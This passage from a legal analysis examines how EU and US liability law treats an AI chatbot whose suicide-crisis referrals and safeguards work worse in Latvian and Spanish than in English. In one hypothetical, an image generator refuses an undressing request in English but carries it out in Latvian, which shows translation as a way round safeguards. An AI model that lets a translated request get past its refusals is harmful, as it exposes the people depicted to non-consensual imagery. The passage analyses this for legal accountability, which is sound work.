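Missed referrals fit the chapter less easily. The chapter gives risks to public mental health and non-discrimination as examples for developers to consider, and lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the possible sources. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models also miss signs of crisis, so a developer could reasonably argue that its weaker safeguards in Latvian do not meet this condition. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about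 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks at the frontier of AI.

The Code's reporting rules may do more to expose weaker safeguards in some languages. Signatories must report a death to the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning that their model directly or indirectly led to it, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. Later reports must analyse the cause and include the user's inputs, which would show the language of the conversation. Several reports involving Latvian users could reveal a pattern, but the developer would first have to recognise that a missing referral contributed to the harm.

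### Whether performance in each language is voluntary

For general chatbots, the text of the Act supports the criticism that it leaves performance in different languages largely to companies' choice. Article 95 only encourages companies to apply the high-risk requirements to other systems, through voluntary codes of conduct. The 2026 amendments allow companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in ordinary AI systems, but state that this "does not create any obligation" to look. The vendor in the standing example doesn't need this permission, because it can find its gap by testing with invented messages.

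The criticism is too broad for high-risk systems. A provider that advertises a hiring tool in Latvian but has no Latvian test data would struggle to comply with Articles 9 and 10, and one that conceals a known weakness in Latvian from employers would breach Article 13. It remains unclear how large a gap between languages a provider may leave after finding and disclosing it.

One binding safeguard rule also applies to general products and took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies even if the provider never intended such images, when they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, these safeguards could include refusal training and filters, and providers must account for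 foreseeable ways of getting round them.

Suppose an image generator refuses a request in English to undress a named woman but carries out the same request in Latvian. Translating a request is a foreseeable way to get around safeguards, so a regulator could treat the product as banned because of its weakness in Latvian, even though the rule doesn't mention language. No authority has tested this reading. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for chatbots that fail people at risk of suicide, so the strongest promises about how these chatbots perform in each language are still the companies' voluntary pledges.

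### Enforcement and compensation

National market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the amendments, it also has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and for AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. A small Latvian company's hiring tool, built on another company's model, would therefore normally come under Latvia's authority, while ChatGPT would normally come under the AI Office.

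When AI is part of a very large platform or search engine, the regulator starts with the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The Commission is therefore likely to examine ChatGPT's Latvian safeguards under that law first, since it includes an explicit duty to consider language.

A Latvian authority that suspects ChatGPT doesn't comply with the AI Act can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office must answer within four months. The authority has to name the provision that OpenAI has allegedly infringed. A list of cases where ChatGPT failed to make referrals in Latvian wouldn't be enough on its own, because no article clearly requires a general chatbot to make them.

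Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office can also make a company's promises legally binding, which could include a promise to test in named languages. The Office must publish such decisions, but it may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, so claimants can't count on seeing a company's internal tests.

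Equality bodies can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act by asking the market surveillance authority. For the hiring tool, these could include the test results for each language, which a discrimination claimant needs. For the chatbot, there may be little to obtain because the vendor had no duty to produce such results.

Individuals can complain to a market surveillance authority. A job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk hiring tool can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. But the AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, gives users no right to compensation. A Latvian user injured after a missed referral would have to sue under other laws, where a breach of a safety rule can help prove that the product was defective.

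## The EU's new product liability law and a chatbot that is less safe in one language

The EU's new product liability law gives the injured Latvian user in the standing example a right to compensation that the AI Act doesn't provide. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took every care, and it counts software as a product. The user has a good argument that the chatbot is defective, but it is harder to prove that a referral would have prevented the suicide attempt. The vendor can also argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which the law doesn't cover. No court has yet decided a case like this under the directive.

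### Start date and national laws

The directive replaces one from 1985. As first published, the new directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old one continued only for products placed on the market before that day, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

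A chatbot launched earlier stays under the 1985 rules, which are much less useful to its users. Mantrov (2023) argues in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* that a computer program wasn't a product under those rules because it isn't a movable thing. However, a "substantial modification" brings old software under the new law, even if the vendor makes it through an update. Unless product safety rules set a different test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might qualify, but a small correction wouldn't.

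An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a company until their country has transposed it, or written it into national law. All 27 member states must do this by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October, but Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

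Latvia has a draft law on defects in goods and services that is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to the Cabinet of Ministers' *Anotācija (ex-ante) 26-TA-668*. It isn't clear whether parliament has passed it. If Latvia misses the directive's deadline, its courts will have to interpret existing Latvian law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured user may be able to claim compensation from the state.

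### Who pays, and for what

Software is a product under the new law whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A chatbot that is free to use also counts if the vendor supplies it as part of its business. The law exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is not exempt.

The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the vendor licensed a defective model from another company, the user can seek full compensation from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also sue its importer or authorised representative, which matters because most of the leading chatbots are American.

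The injured person can claim for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, psychological damage must be medically certified, affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. The lasting injuries in the standing example clearly qualify, but ordinary distress after a bad conversation doesn't.

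Discrimination and purely financial loss aren't enough on their own for a claim under this law either. A Latvian user who gets weaker protection but comes to no harm has no claim, and can't use the law to recover the price of a subscription.

The user has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. A user who learns of the safety gap late is better off under this rule than under the two-year limit in the Rohingya refugees' case. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

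### The defect test in the standing example

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including several listed in the article that matter for the chatbot, which made 95 referrals in 100 tests in English and 70 in Latvian.

The court must decide what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured user expected. This test applies even though most people have probably never wondered how well a chatbot recognises a crisis in Latvian. The answer depends partly on how the vendor presents the product. A vendor that advertises in Latvian without mentioning weaker safeguards gives the impression that Latvian speakers are getting the same product as everyone else.

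The law takes into account a product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which is broader than the use a vendor intends. The vendor could argue that people expect a general chatbot to answer questions, not to prevent suicide. But it built a crisis referral into this chatbot, so it can hardly say that it didn't foresee messages from people in crisis. Terms of service that tell users not to rely on the chatbot in an emergency wouldn't make those messages less foreseeable.

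Article 7 also covers the specific needs of the group for whom the product is intended. Latvian speakers are such a group because the vendor markets the chatbot to them. They need a referral they can read and a helpline that serves them. This argument would be weaker if the vendor had never offered Latvian and the chatbot happened to answer in it.

Under another provision, the court must take into account any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. A crisis classifier also fits this description, though a general chatbot doesn't. If the vendor bought the classifier from another company, the user could argue that this component was itself defective and sue its maker as well.

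The safer English version is useful evidence, but a product isn't defective for the sole reason that a better one exists. The vendor could argue that the English version is a separate, better product. The user would reply that there is only one chatbot, sold under one name, with uneven safeguards. Even if the court treated the two versions as separate products, the word "sole" would allow it to consider the English results alongside the advertising and the foreseeable use.

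The English score also doesn't prove that 95 referrals were achievable in Latvian, for which there is less data. Unlike many American courts, the directive doesn't require the user to prove that a safer design was possible, but such proof would still help to show what people are entitled to expect. A competitor's chatbot that scored 90 in Latvian would be better evidence than the vendor's own English score. An expert's demonstration that retraining the model raised its Latvian score at modest cost would also be better evidence.

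The excuse that data was scarce is stronger for Latvian than for Spanish, but it counts for less under the product liability law than in a negligence claim. The public doesn't know how much Latvian text a developer had, and the vendor chose to sell the product in Latvian anyway. On these facts, a court could reasonably find the chatbot defective in both Latvian and Spanish. This is uncertain mainly because the law sets no minimum score, and 70 referrals in 100 might be normal for chatbots in Latvian.

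### Evidence and presumptions

The user must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, a user whose evidence makes the claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The conversation and a hundred test messages in each language might be enough. The user could then ask for the vendor's test results by language and its records of what the classifier did during the conversation.

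The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also make the vendor compile existing data into a new document, such as a table of referral rates by language. But Article 9 covers only evidence the vendor has. If the vendor never tested its safeguards in Latvian, there are no results to disclose, and the article doesn't require the vendor to run the tests.

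Article 10 lists situations in which a court must presume part of the claim, unless the vendor proves otherwise:

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Standing example |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect | Likely to matter if the vendor withholds test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Unlikely for a general chatbot |
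| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Unlikely, because a missed referral isn't obvious |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causation | Arguable |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Arguable |

The rule on mandatory safety requirements links product liability to the AI Act. Suppose the vendor advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression, and it therefore counted as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. From August 2028, the AI Act would require the vendor to test the chatbot on data that represent its intended users. If the user showed that the vendor had no Latvian test data, the court could find that the vendor had broken a rule meant to protect patients' health. The court would then presume the chatbot defective, and the vendor would have to prove that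 it was safe.

The same argument fails for the general chatbot because the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to it. The vendor must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but a court is unlikely to regard that as a rule meant to prevent suicide. The hiring tool must meet the high-risk requirements, but the product liability law doesn't compensate people for losing a job opportunity.

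### Proving that the missing referral caused the injury

In the standing example, there is an 83% chance that the user would have got a referral in English. If a referral has a probability *p* of preventing the attempt, the chance that the defect caused the injury is 0.83 × *p*, which is more than 50% only if *p* is more than 60%.

Many European courts require more than a 50% probability. A court that required 90% would rule against the user even if referrals always worked, because the probability could never exceed 83%. An expert might raise that figure by repeating the user's conversation in English, but a presumption would help the user more.

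The court must presume causation if the injury is typical of the defect, and it judges this mainly from similar cases. The user can argue that a crisis referral is meant to prevent self-harm. The vendor will answer that people attempt suicide for many reasons and that missed referrals don't typically lead to it. No earlier rulings settle the point.

Lawmakers wrote the presumption for excessively difficult cases partly with AI in mind. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant doesn't have to show how the AI system works or why this makes causation hard to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect is a likely cause. The main difficulty here is also knowing what a person in crisis would have done, which isn't a technical question. But Article 10 mentions technical complexity only as an example, so the court could consider other difficulties. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and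 Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and that this may conflict with the directive.

The vendor might also argue that the user was partly to blame, since a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The court would then have to decide whether someone in a suicidal crisis can be at fault. In comments on the Latvian draft (Cabinet of Ministers, *Atzinumi 26-TA-668*), Latvia's Justice Ministry warned that manufacturers might too easily escape all liability by pointing to minor failings in the injured person's conduct.

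### The vendor's defences

A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the vendor knew. A hundred messages in Latvian were enough to reveal this defect, so the defence should fail. It makes no difference if nobody knew how to fix the defect, because the defence covers only defects that couldn't be discovered. The defence might work for a much rarer failure, such as one that only a particular mixture of Latvian and Russian slang triggers.

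Countries may also remove this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will largely keep it. The vendor also cannot avoid liability by showing that the chatbot worked well in Latvian at launch and that a later update damaged its safeguards, because it remains liable for defects in software under its control.

A clear notice of limits would help the vendor more, but the vendor in the standing example gave none. Suppose it had told users in Latvian, before every conversation, that the chatbot often fails to recognise a crisis in their language. That notice would be part of the product's presentation, so it would affect what people are entitled to expect. But under the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 bars contract terms that exclude or limit liability. A general statement that "AI can make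 mistakes" would help the vendor little. A Latvian notice that also gave a helpline number would help much more, because it would make the product safer.

The vendor's strongest legal argument is that the chatbot's answers are information. The law's preamble states that information isn't a product and that the law shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The vendor can also rely on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which concerned a newspaper column.

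In December 2016 the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung published advice on treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The article said to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service, the newspaper was only its medium, and the mistake was unrelated to the newspaper's own characteristics. Neither the publisher, the printer nor the author was liable without fault. Mantrov notes that the publisher might have been liable if the ink had caused the rash.

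A chatbot that gives dangerous advice about horseradish looks similar to the user. Mantrov expected the same result in *Krone* under a draft of the new directive, even for an electronic newspaper. But Mantrov was writing about articles by human authors and left open how the ruling applies to devices with digital content.

There are good reasons to treat a chatbot differently from a newspaper. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *VI v KRONE* (2021) under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product, as quoted in the judgment, covered movables and electricity but didn't mention software. The new law mentions software, and its preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". A chatbot's answers come from the software itself, whereas a newspaper's paper and ink don't determine what its columnist writes. The preamble also treats the traffic data supplied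 to a navigation system as part of that product, although traffic data are a kind of information.

The user in the standing example also has an advantage over the newspaper reader, because the complaint is that the chatbot failed to recognise and respond to a crisis, not that it gave wrong information. That failure is closer to a faulty alarm than to a bad article. The vendor's argument would be stronger if the chatbot had made a referral but given the wrong telephone number. In Latvia, the distinction could matter less if parliament keeps services in the new law.

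### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

After *Krone*, the reader could still sue under other rules, such as national law on fault. A chatbot user whose product claim fails can also sue for fault, but must prove that the vendor was careless. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such cases easier, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

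A claimant would still have had to prove fault. The court could then have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output or, as the European Parliament explains in a summary, its failure to produce one. For example, if the Latvian user had proved that the vendor carelessly skipped tests in Latvian, the court could have presumed that this was why the chatbot gave no referral. The user would also have had to prove that a referral would have prevented the injury.

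The proposal would have given chatbot users only limited help. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI systems, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* shows, so they excluded a general chatbot. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

A job applicant wrongly rejected by a high-risk hiring tool would have gained more. The applicant could have requested evidence before suing and, where national law allowed it, claimed for kinds of loss that the product liability law leaves out. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal seemed to exclude harm from a human decision when the AI had only given advice. An employer could have relied on this exclusion if a recruiter had confirmed each rejection.

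The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Its official reason, quoted in Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back*, was "No foreseeable agreement". It promised to consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

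Executive Vice-President Virkkunen also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The proposal did leave the definition of fault to each country, but national definitions already differed, and withdrawing the proposal did not reduce those differences.

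US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules in Paris shortly before the February announcement. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal already had poor prospects. Parliament's internal market committee later called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

The dispute resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had caused several security incidents. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate that month, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Pointing to the AI Act doesn't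 help an injured person seeking compensation.

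## English-only warnings in American product liability law

American courts have mostly refused to hold manufacturers liable for giving safety warnings only in English. In the leading case, a company that sold children's aspirin won despite evidence that it had advertised the product in Spanish. These rulings would be of limited help to a chatbot vendor, because the aspirin was the same for every buyer and only the label was a problem for those who didn't read English. In the standing example, the chatbot itself works less well in Spanish and Latvian, so a user can argue that its design is defective if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product.

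### The aspirin case

In March 1986 a mother gave her son, Jorge Ramirez, three aspirin tablets over two days. He was less than four months old and seemed to have a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that studies had linked to aspirin in children with viral infections. It left him with severe brain damage, including blindness and quadriplegia.

The package of St. Joseph Aspirin for Children carried an English warning about Reye's syndrome, with advice to consult a doctor before giving the tablets to children with flu or chickenpox. The mother could read only Spanish. The family's lawyers offered evidence that the manufacturer, Plough, knew Hispanic customers were an important part of its market and had advertised the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York.

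The trial judge granted Plough summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no factual dispute needs one. An appeal court disagreed, because a jury could find it unreasonable to sell the aspirin to these customers without a Spanish warning. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), the California Supreme Court restored the judgment for Plough, and all seven judges agreed on the result. The court held that injury law does not require makers of nonprescription drugs to warn in any language but English, because federal and state rules required only English. It did not decide whether makers of other products must warn in other languages.

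The judges in the boy's case chose to adopt the drug regulators' standard as their own measure of reasonable care, so a court could choose differently for a product with less detailed rules. *Duty to Warn Non-English Speaking and Reading Product Users* (In Compliance Magazine) describes the ruling as preemption, meaning that drug regulation overrode the boy's claim, but the judges didn't hold that regulation left them no choice.

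### Why the court deferred to lawmakers

Obeying a safety regulation is usually a poor defence in American injury law, because courts treat the regulation as a minimum. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can comply with federal safety rules and still be liable for a defective design. The California Supreme Court made an exception in the aspirin case because regulators had dealt in detail with whether warnings must appear in languages other than English. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribed the exact words of several aspirin warnings and encouraged, but didn't require, labels in other languages.

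The FDA also required any drug label that made a "representation" in a foreign language to give all the compulsory information in that language. Maier points out in *Who Is the Foreseeable User?* that this probably discourages manufacturers from adding any Spanish at all. The California court thought a short Spanish notice telling people to get the label translated might still be legal.

California's legislature had also passed many laws about language, and the judges inferred that it had deliberately left out drug labels. Some of those laws required Spanish. Others applied to any language whose speakers made up a set share of the people affected, from 1% to 10%. A third group tied the language of a document to the language of the sale. A door-to-door seller who pitched mainly in Spanish had to provide the written contract in Spanish too, and consultants advising homeowners facing foreclosure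 had a similar duty.

The judges also had practical objections. The parties agreed that people in the United States speak over 148 languages. If juries decided each case separately, a manufacturer could foresee that someone who read only one of those languages would eventually buy its drug. It would probably add warnings in many of them, which would raise prices and waste paper. The inserts might become so long that users couldn't find their own language. The FDA had once required manufacturers to supply Spanish leaflets for prescription drugs on request, but manufacturers had trouble getting accurate translations. The agency later dropped the leaflets altogether.

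Civil rights groups and others supporting the family proposed a compromise that would require manufacturers to give warnings only in the languages they advertised in. That would have answered most of the objection about 148 languages. The judges replied that the legislature had used the same approach elsewhere and should decide whether to extend it to drugs. They did not call the idea unworkable.

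### Causation and misleading advertisements

Even if Plough had had a duty to warn in Spanish, the family might have lost on causation. Other people in the household could have translated the label, but the mother didn't ask them. A hospital doctor recommended medicines without aspirin, but the mother kept giving aspirin. She had also never seen or heard Plough's advertisements, and had bought the product on a friend's recommendation.

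The family also argued that the English warning itself was inadequate. The court rejected this claim because the mother hadn't read the warning or had it translated, so its wording couldn't have affected what she did. That reasoning doesn't defeat a claim over a missing Spanish warning, which she might have read. The California Supreme Court acknowledged that a Spanish warning might have prevented the injury if she had followed it.

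The court left open whether a manufacturer could be liable if its foreign-language advertising seriously misled people about a product's risks and a customer who couldn't read the accurate English warning relied on that advertising.

Justice Stanley Mosk wrote in a separate opinion that an advertisement praising a drug's benefits in Spanish should count as misleading unless the company also warns Spanish readers of the dangers in a way likely to reach them before they take the drug. The warning wouldn't have to be in the advertisement or on the label, and a package insert might be enough. No other judge joined the opinion, so it isn't binding, but a claimant could use its reasoning.

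That argument would apply to the chatbot in the standing example only if the vendor had actually advertised it, since offering it in Spanish wouldn't be enough. If the vendor had told Spanish speakers in California that the chatbot was a safe companion in hard times, and a user had relied on this, the vendor's silence about missed referrals would look much like the conduct Mosk described. The Federal Trade Commission can also bring deception cases.

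### Products marketed to Spanish speakers

A federal judge in Miami took a different approach a year before the aspirin ruling. *Stanley Industries, Inc. v. WM Barr & Co., Inc* (1992) arose from a factory fire in August 1988, allegedly caused by rags soaked in linseed oil, which can ignite by themselves. Two brothers from Nicaragua had used the oil that day for the first time. The can carried an English warning but no symbols. One brother couldn't read English and the other had difficulty understanding it. Both testified that they would have asked for more information if they had seen a Spanish warning.

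Home Depot, which sold the oil, advertised regularly on Spanish-language television, on four radio stations and in a newspaper. Because of this advertising and the many workers in Miami whose first language wasn't English, Judge Federico Moreno held that a jury should decide whether an adequate warning needed another language or a symbol.

Maier presents this as a case where the court was willing to impose liability, but the judge only allowed a trial. The jury found for Home Depot in November 1993, according to In Compliance Magazine. Three days before the verdict, Home Depot had reportedly asked many of its suppliers to add Spanish to their labels and instructions. The decision to allow a trial thus changed the company's conduct even though the claimant lost.

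Judges in later Florida cases were less receptive. In *Medina v. Louisville Ladder, Inc.* (2007), Medina, who knew very little English, bought an attic ladder from Home Depot with English-only instructions. He installed it with a handyman who apparently couldn't read them either, and they didn't trim the legs to fit. Medina and his sons used the ladder 25 to 40 times before it collapsed under him. Judge Anne Conway declined to follow the Miami ruling, calling it "isolated precedent", and found no sign that Florida law required bilingual warnings on consumer products. Home Depot's Spanish advertising and bilingual aisle signs didn't change the result.

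*Farias v. Mr. Heater, Inc* concerned a Cuban-born woman who used two propane heaters indoors, and whose house then caught fire. She had looked at pictures on the box and assumed that the heaters were safe in a home. The trial judge refused to follow Moreno's ruling and added that the facts differed because nobody had marketed the heaters to Spanish speakers. On appeal in 2012, the Eleventh Circuit relied on that difference and did not reject Moreno's reasoning. It also found the English warnings clear enough that no trial was needed.

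| Case | Product | Marketing in Spanish | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanley* | Linseed oil | Television, radio and newspaper | Trial allowed, then a verdict for Home Depot |
| *Ramirez* | Aspirin | Advertisements the mother hadn't seen | Manufacturer won without a trial |
| *Medina* | Attic ladder | General advertising by the retailer | Manufacturer and retailer won without a trial |
| *Farias* | Propane heater | No evidence of any for the heater | Manufacturers and retailer won without a trial |

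The Florida judges disagreed partly about whether a judge or a jury should decide. Judges decide whether a company has a duty, while juries often decide whether a warning was adequate. *Does Florida Recognize a Duty to Warn in Spanish*, by Carlton Fields, the law firm that defended the heater case on appeal, argues that by letting a jury consider whether English was adequate, Moreno assumed a duty to warn in Spanish existed.

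Claimants have occasionally done better with workplace accidents. Momsen's *Discharging the Duty to Warn with Multilingual Warning Labels* describes a 1965 case in which two farm labourers from Puerto Rico used a poisonous insecticide. One couldn't read English and the other read only some. A jury held the manufacturer liable, and an appeal court upheld the verdict because the label might have needed danger symbols. Momsen concludes that American courts generally don't hold manufacturers liable for English-only warnings unless they advertise in a market where people speak another language.

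The vendor in the standing example markets its chatbot in Spanish and Latvian, so its position is closer to Home Depot's in the linseed oil case than in the heater case. A Spanish speaker in Miami could rely on both facts that persuaded Moreno. A Latvian speaker could show that the vendor had advertised in Latvian, but not that much of the local workforce spoke it. If the chatbot could answer in Latvian but the vendor had not marketed it in that language, the heater case would be a serious obstacle to a claim over warnings.

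### The same reasons applied to a chatbot

Most of the practical objections in the aspirin case don't apply to a chatbot. An on-screen warning costs nothing to print and takes no space from other warnings, and the vendor can show it only in the language the user is writing. The product already writes in Spanish and Latvian, so the vendor can hardly claim that it can't translate the warning, though it should pay a native speaker to check the wording.

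The number of languages still matters for testing. A hundred test messages in each of 148 languages would total 14,800 messages. Software can send them cheaply, but finding people who can judge the answers in every language would be difficult. A vendor whose chatbot answers in any language could fairly raise this objection, but the vendor in the example advertises in three languages and would need to test only two besides English.

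Of the court's reasons, only deference to lawmakers could apply to chatbots. The vendor could argue that legislators should decide which languages a chatbot must handle safely, since they can weigh the cost against the number of people each language would help. But the California Supreme Court deferred to rules that specified the words and language of a drug warning. To rely on the ruling, the vendor would have to identify rules that specify which languages a chatbot must handle safely.

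A law requiring vendors to refer suicidal users to help, without mentioning language, would probably not be enough to protect vendors from liability, because a court could treat it as an ordinary minimum. It might even help a user who sues. In California, breaking a safety statute raises a presumption of negligence, and a chatbot that misses 30 in 100 Latvian messages from suicidal users might be breaking such a law. The vendor would then have to justify or excuse the violation.

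Lawmakers sometimes require product warnings in two languages. *In Compliance Magazine* gives the examples of charcoal for grilling, which needs warnings in English and Spanish nationwide, and five-gallon buckets sold in California. A vendor could cite these rules to argue that legislators act when they see a need, and so chose not to require bilingual warnings on other products. That argument is weaker for a new product, which legislators may not have considered yet.

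California's laws on the language of a sale offer chatbot users a helpful principle, that a company seeking customers in a language should also inform them in it. Unlike laws that require a minimum share of speakers, they can protect people whose language has few speakers, such as Latvian. But the laws the court listed in 1993 cover contracts and disclosures in particular transactions. Even if a similar law applied to chatbot subscriptions, the vendor could comply by translating its terms without improving the chatbot's crisis referrals.

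### A missing warning or a worse design

American product liability claims usually allege a manufacturing mistake, a defective design or a failure to warn, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*. The aspirin, linseed oil, ladder and heater cases were mainly about warnings. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a widely used summary of American law, treats a product as defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable danger and the lack of that warning makes the product "not reasonably safe", but it contains no guidance on the language of warnings.

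The running example is mainly a design case, because the chatbot responds worse to the same message when a user writes it in Latvian. If the ladder company had packed weaker ladders in boxes with Spanish labels, the complaint would have been that some customers got a worse ladder, not that the company had a duty to translate the instructions.

The aspirin label described a danger of the aspirin, whereas a crisis referral responds to a danger the user is already in. The vendor might argue that a referral is also a kind of warning, so the user is asking for more warnings in Latvian, but this difference makes the comparison unconvincing. A referral is more like an airbag, which doesn't cause the crash but can be defective if it fails to open. The vendor also built the referral to work in Latvian, and it does so 70 times in 100.

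A design claim avoids a problem that hurt several of the earlier claimants. Under the Florida law that the trial judge applied in *Farias*, people who don't read a label generally can't blame their injury on its wording. The chatbot user doesn't have to prove they read anything, because the failure happened after they wrote to the chatbot. But they must still prove that a referral would have prevented the injury.

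Many American courts also require proof that a safer design was possible, and the chatbot's English score alone wouldn't prove that for Latvian. The user would need an expert, whose background would matter. In *Medina*, Conway excluded a mechanical engineer's opinion on bilingual instructions because the engineer had never worked on product warnings and had no reliable method. Repeated tests of the chatbot in each language would be much stronger evidence than a general opinion that Latvian users deserve better.

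A user could bring a separate warning claim because the vendor hasn't told anyone that its safeguards are weaker in Spanish and Latvian. This claim is closer to the older cases and probably harder to win. The user would have to show that such a notice would have changed what they did, for instance by leading them to write in English or use another service. The brothers in the linseed oil case could testify to what they would have done, but when a family sues after a suicide, the user is no longer alive to testify.

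### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies to products, not services, and the prevailing view has been that software isn't a product (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The best-known ruling on chatbots departs from that view.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with characters on the Character.AI app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that he had sent the chatbots many messages about suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the product claim, arguing that its app was software, not a tangible good.

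On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway, who had rejected the ladder claim 18 years earlier, let the suit against Google and Character.AI continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the ruling's central passage, which treats the app as a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in it, rather than from its ideas or expressions. In July 2025 Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review.

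That distinction favours the user in the running example, who is complaining about a missed crisis rather than anything the chatbot wrote. Conway's two rulings also suggest that a Florida claimant would do better to challenge the chatbot's design than to demand a translated warning.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so it didn't establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend that began with lawsuits over social media addiction, in which courts consider how a digital product functions rather than whether it is tangible.

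OpenAI disputes that approach. According to the National Law Review, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases that a court has combined into one proceeding, a description that would defeat the product claims if the court accepted it. It has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time.

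Freedom of speech may be a bigger obstacle to these claims than the definition of a product. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the Constitution protects what chatbots write, and that this would defeat most injury claims, including those for negligence. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. The defence would be awkward for the vendor in the running example, because it would have to claim a right to withhold a helpline message that it wants its chatbot to send.

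If a court decided that the chatbot was a service, the injured user could still sue for negligence. The most obvious evidence of carelessness would be that the company had not run the same hundred tests in Spanish and Latvian as in English, or had run them and ignored the results.

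## Italy's case against DeepSeek over warnings in English

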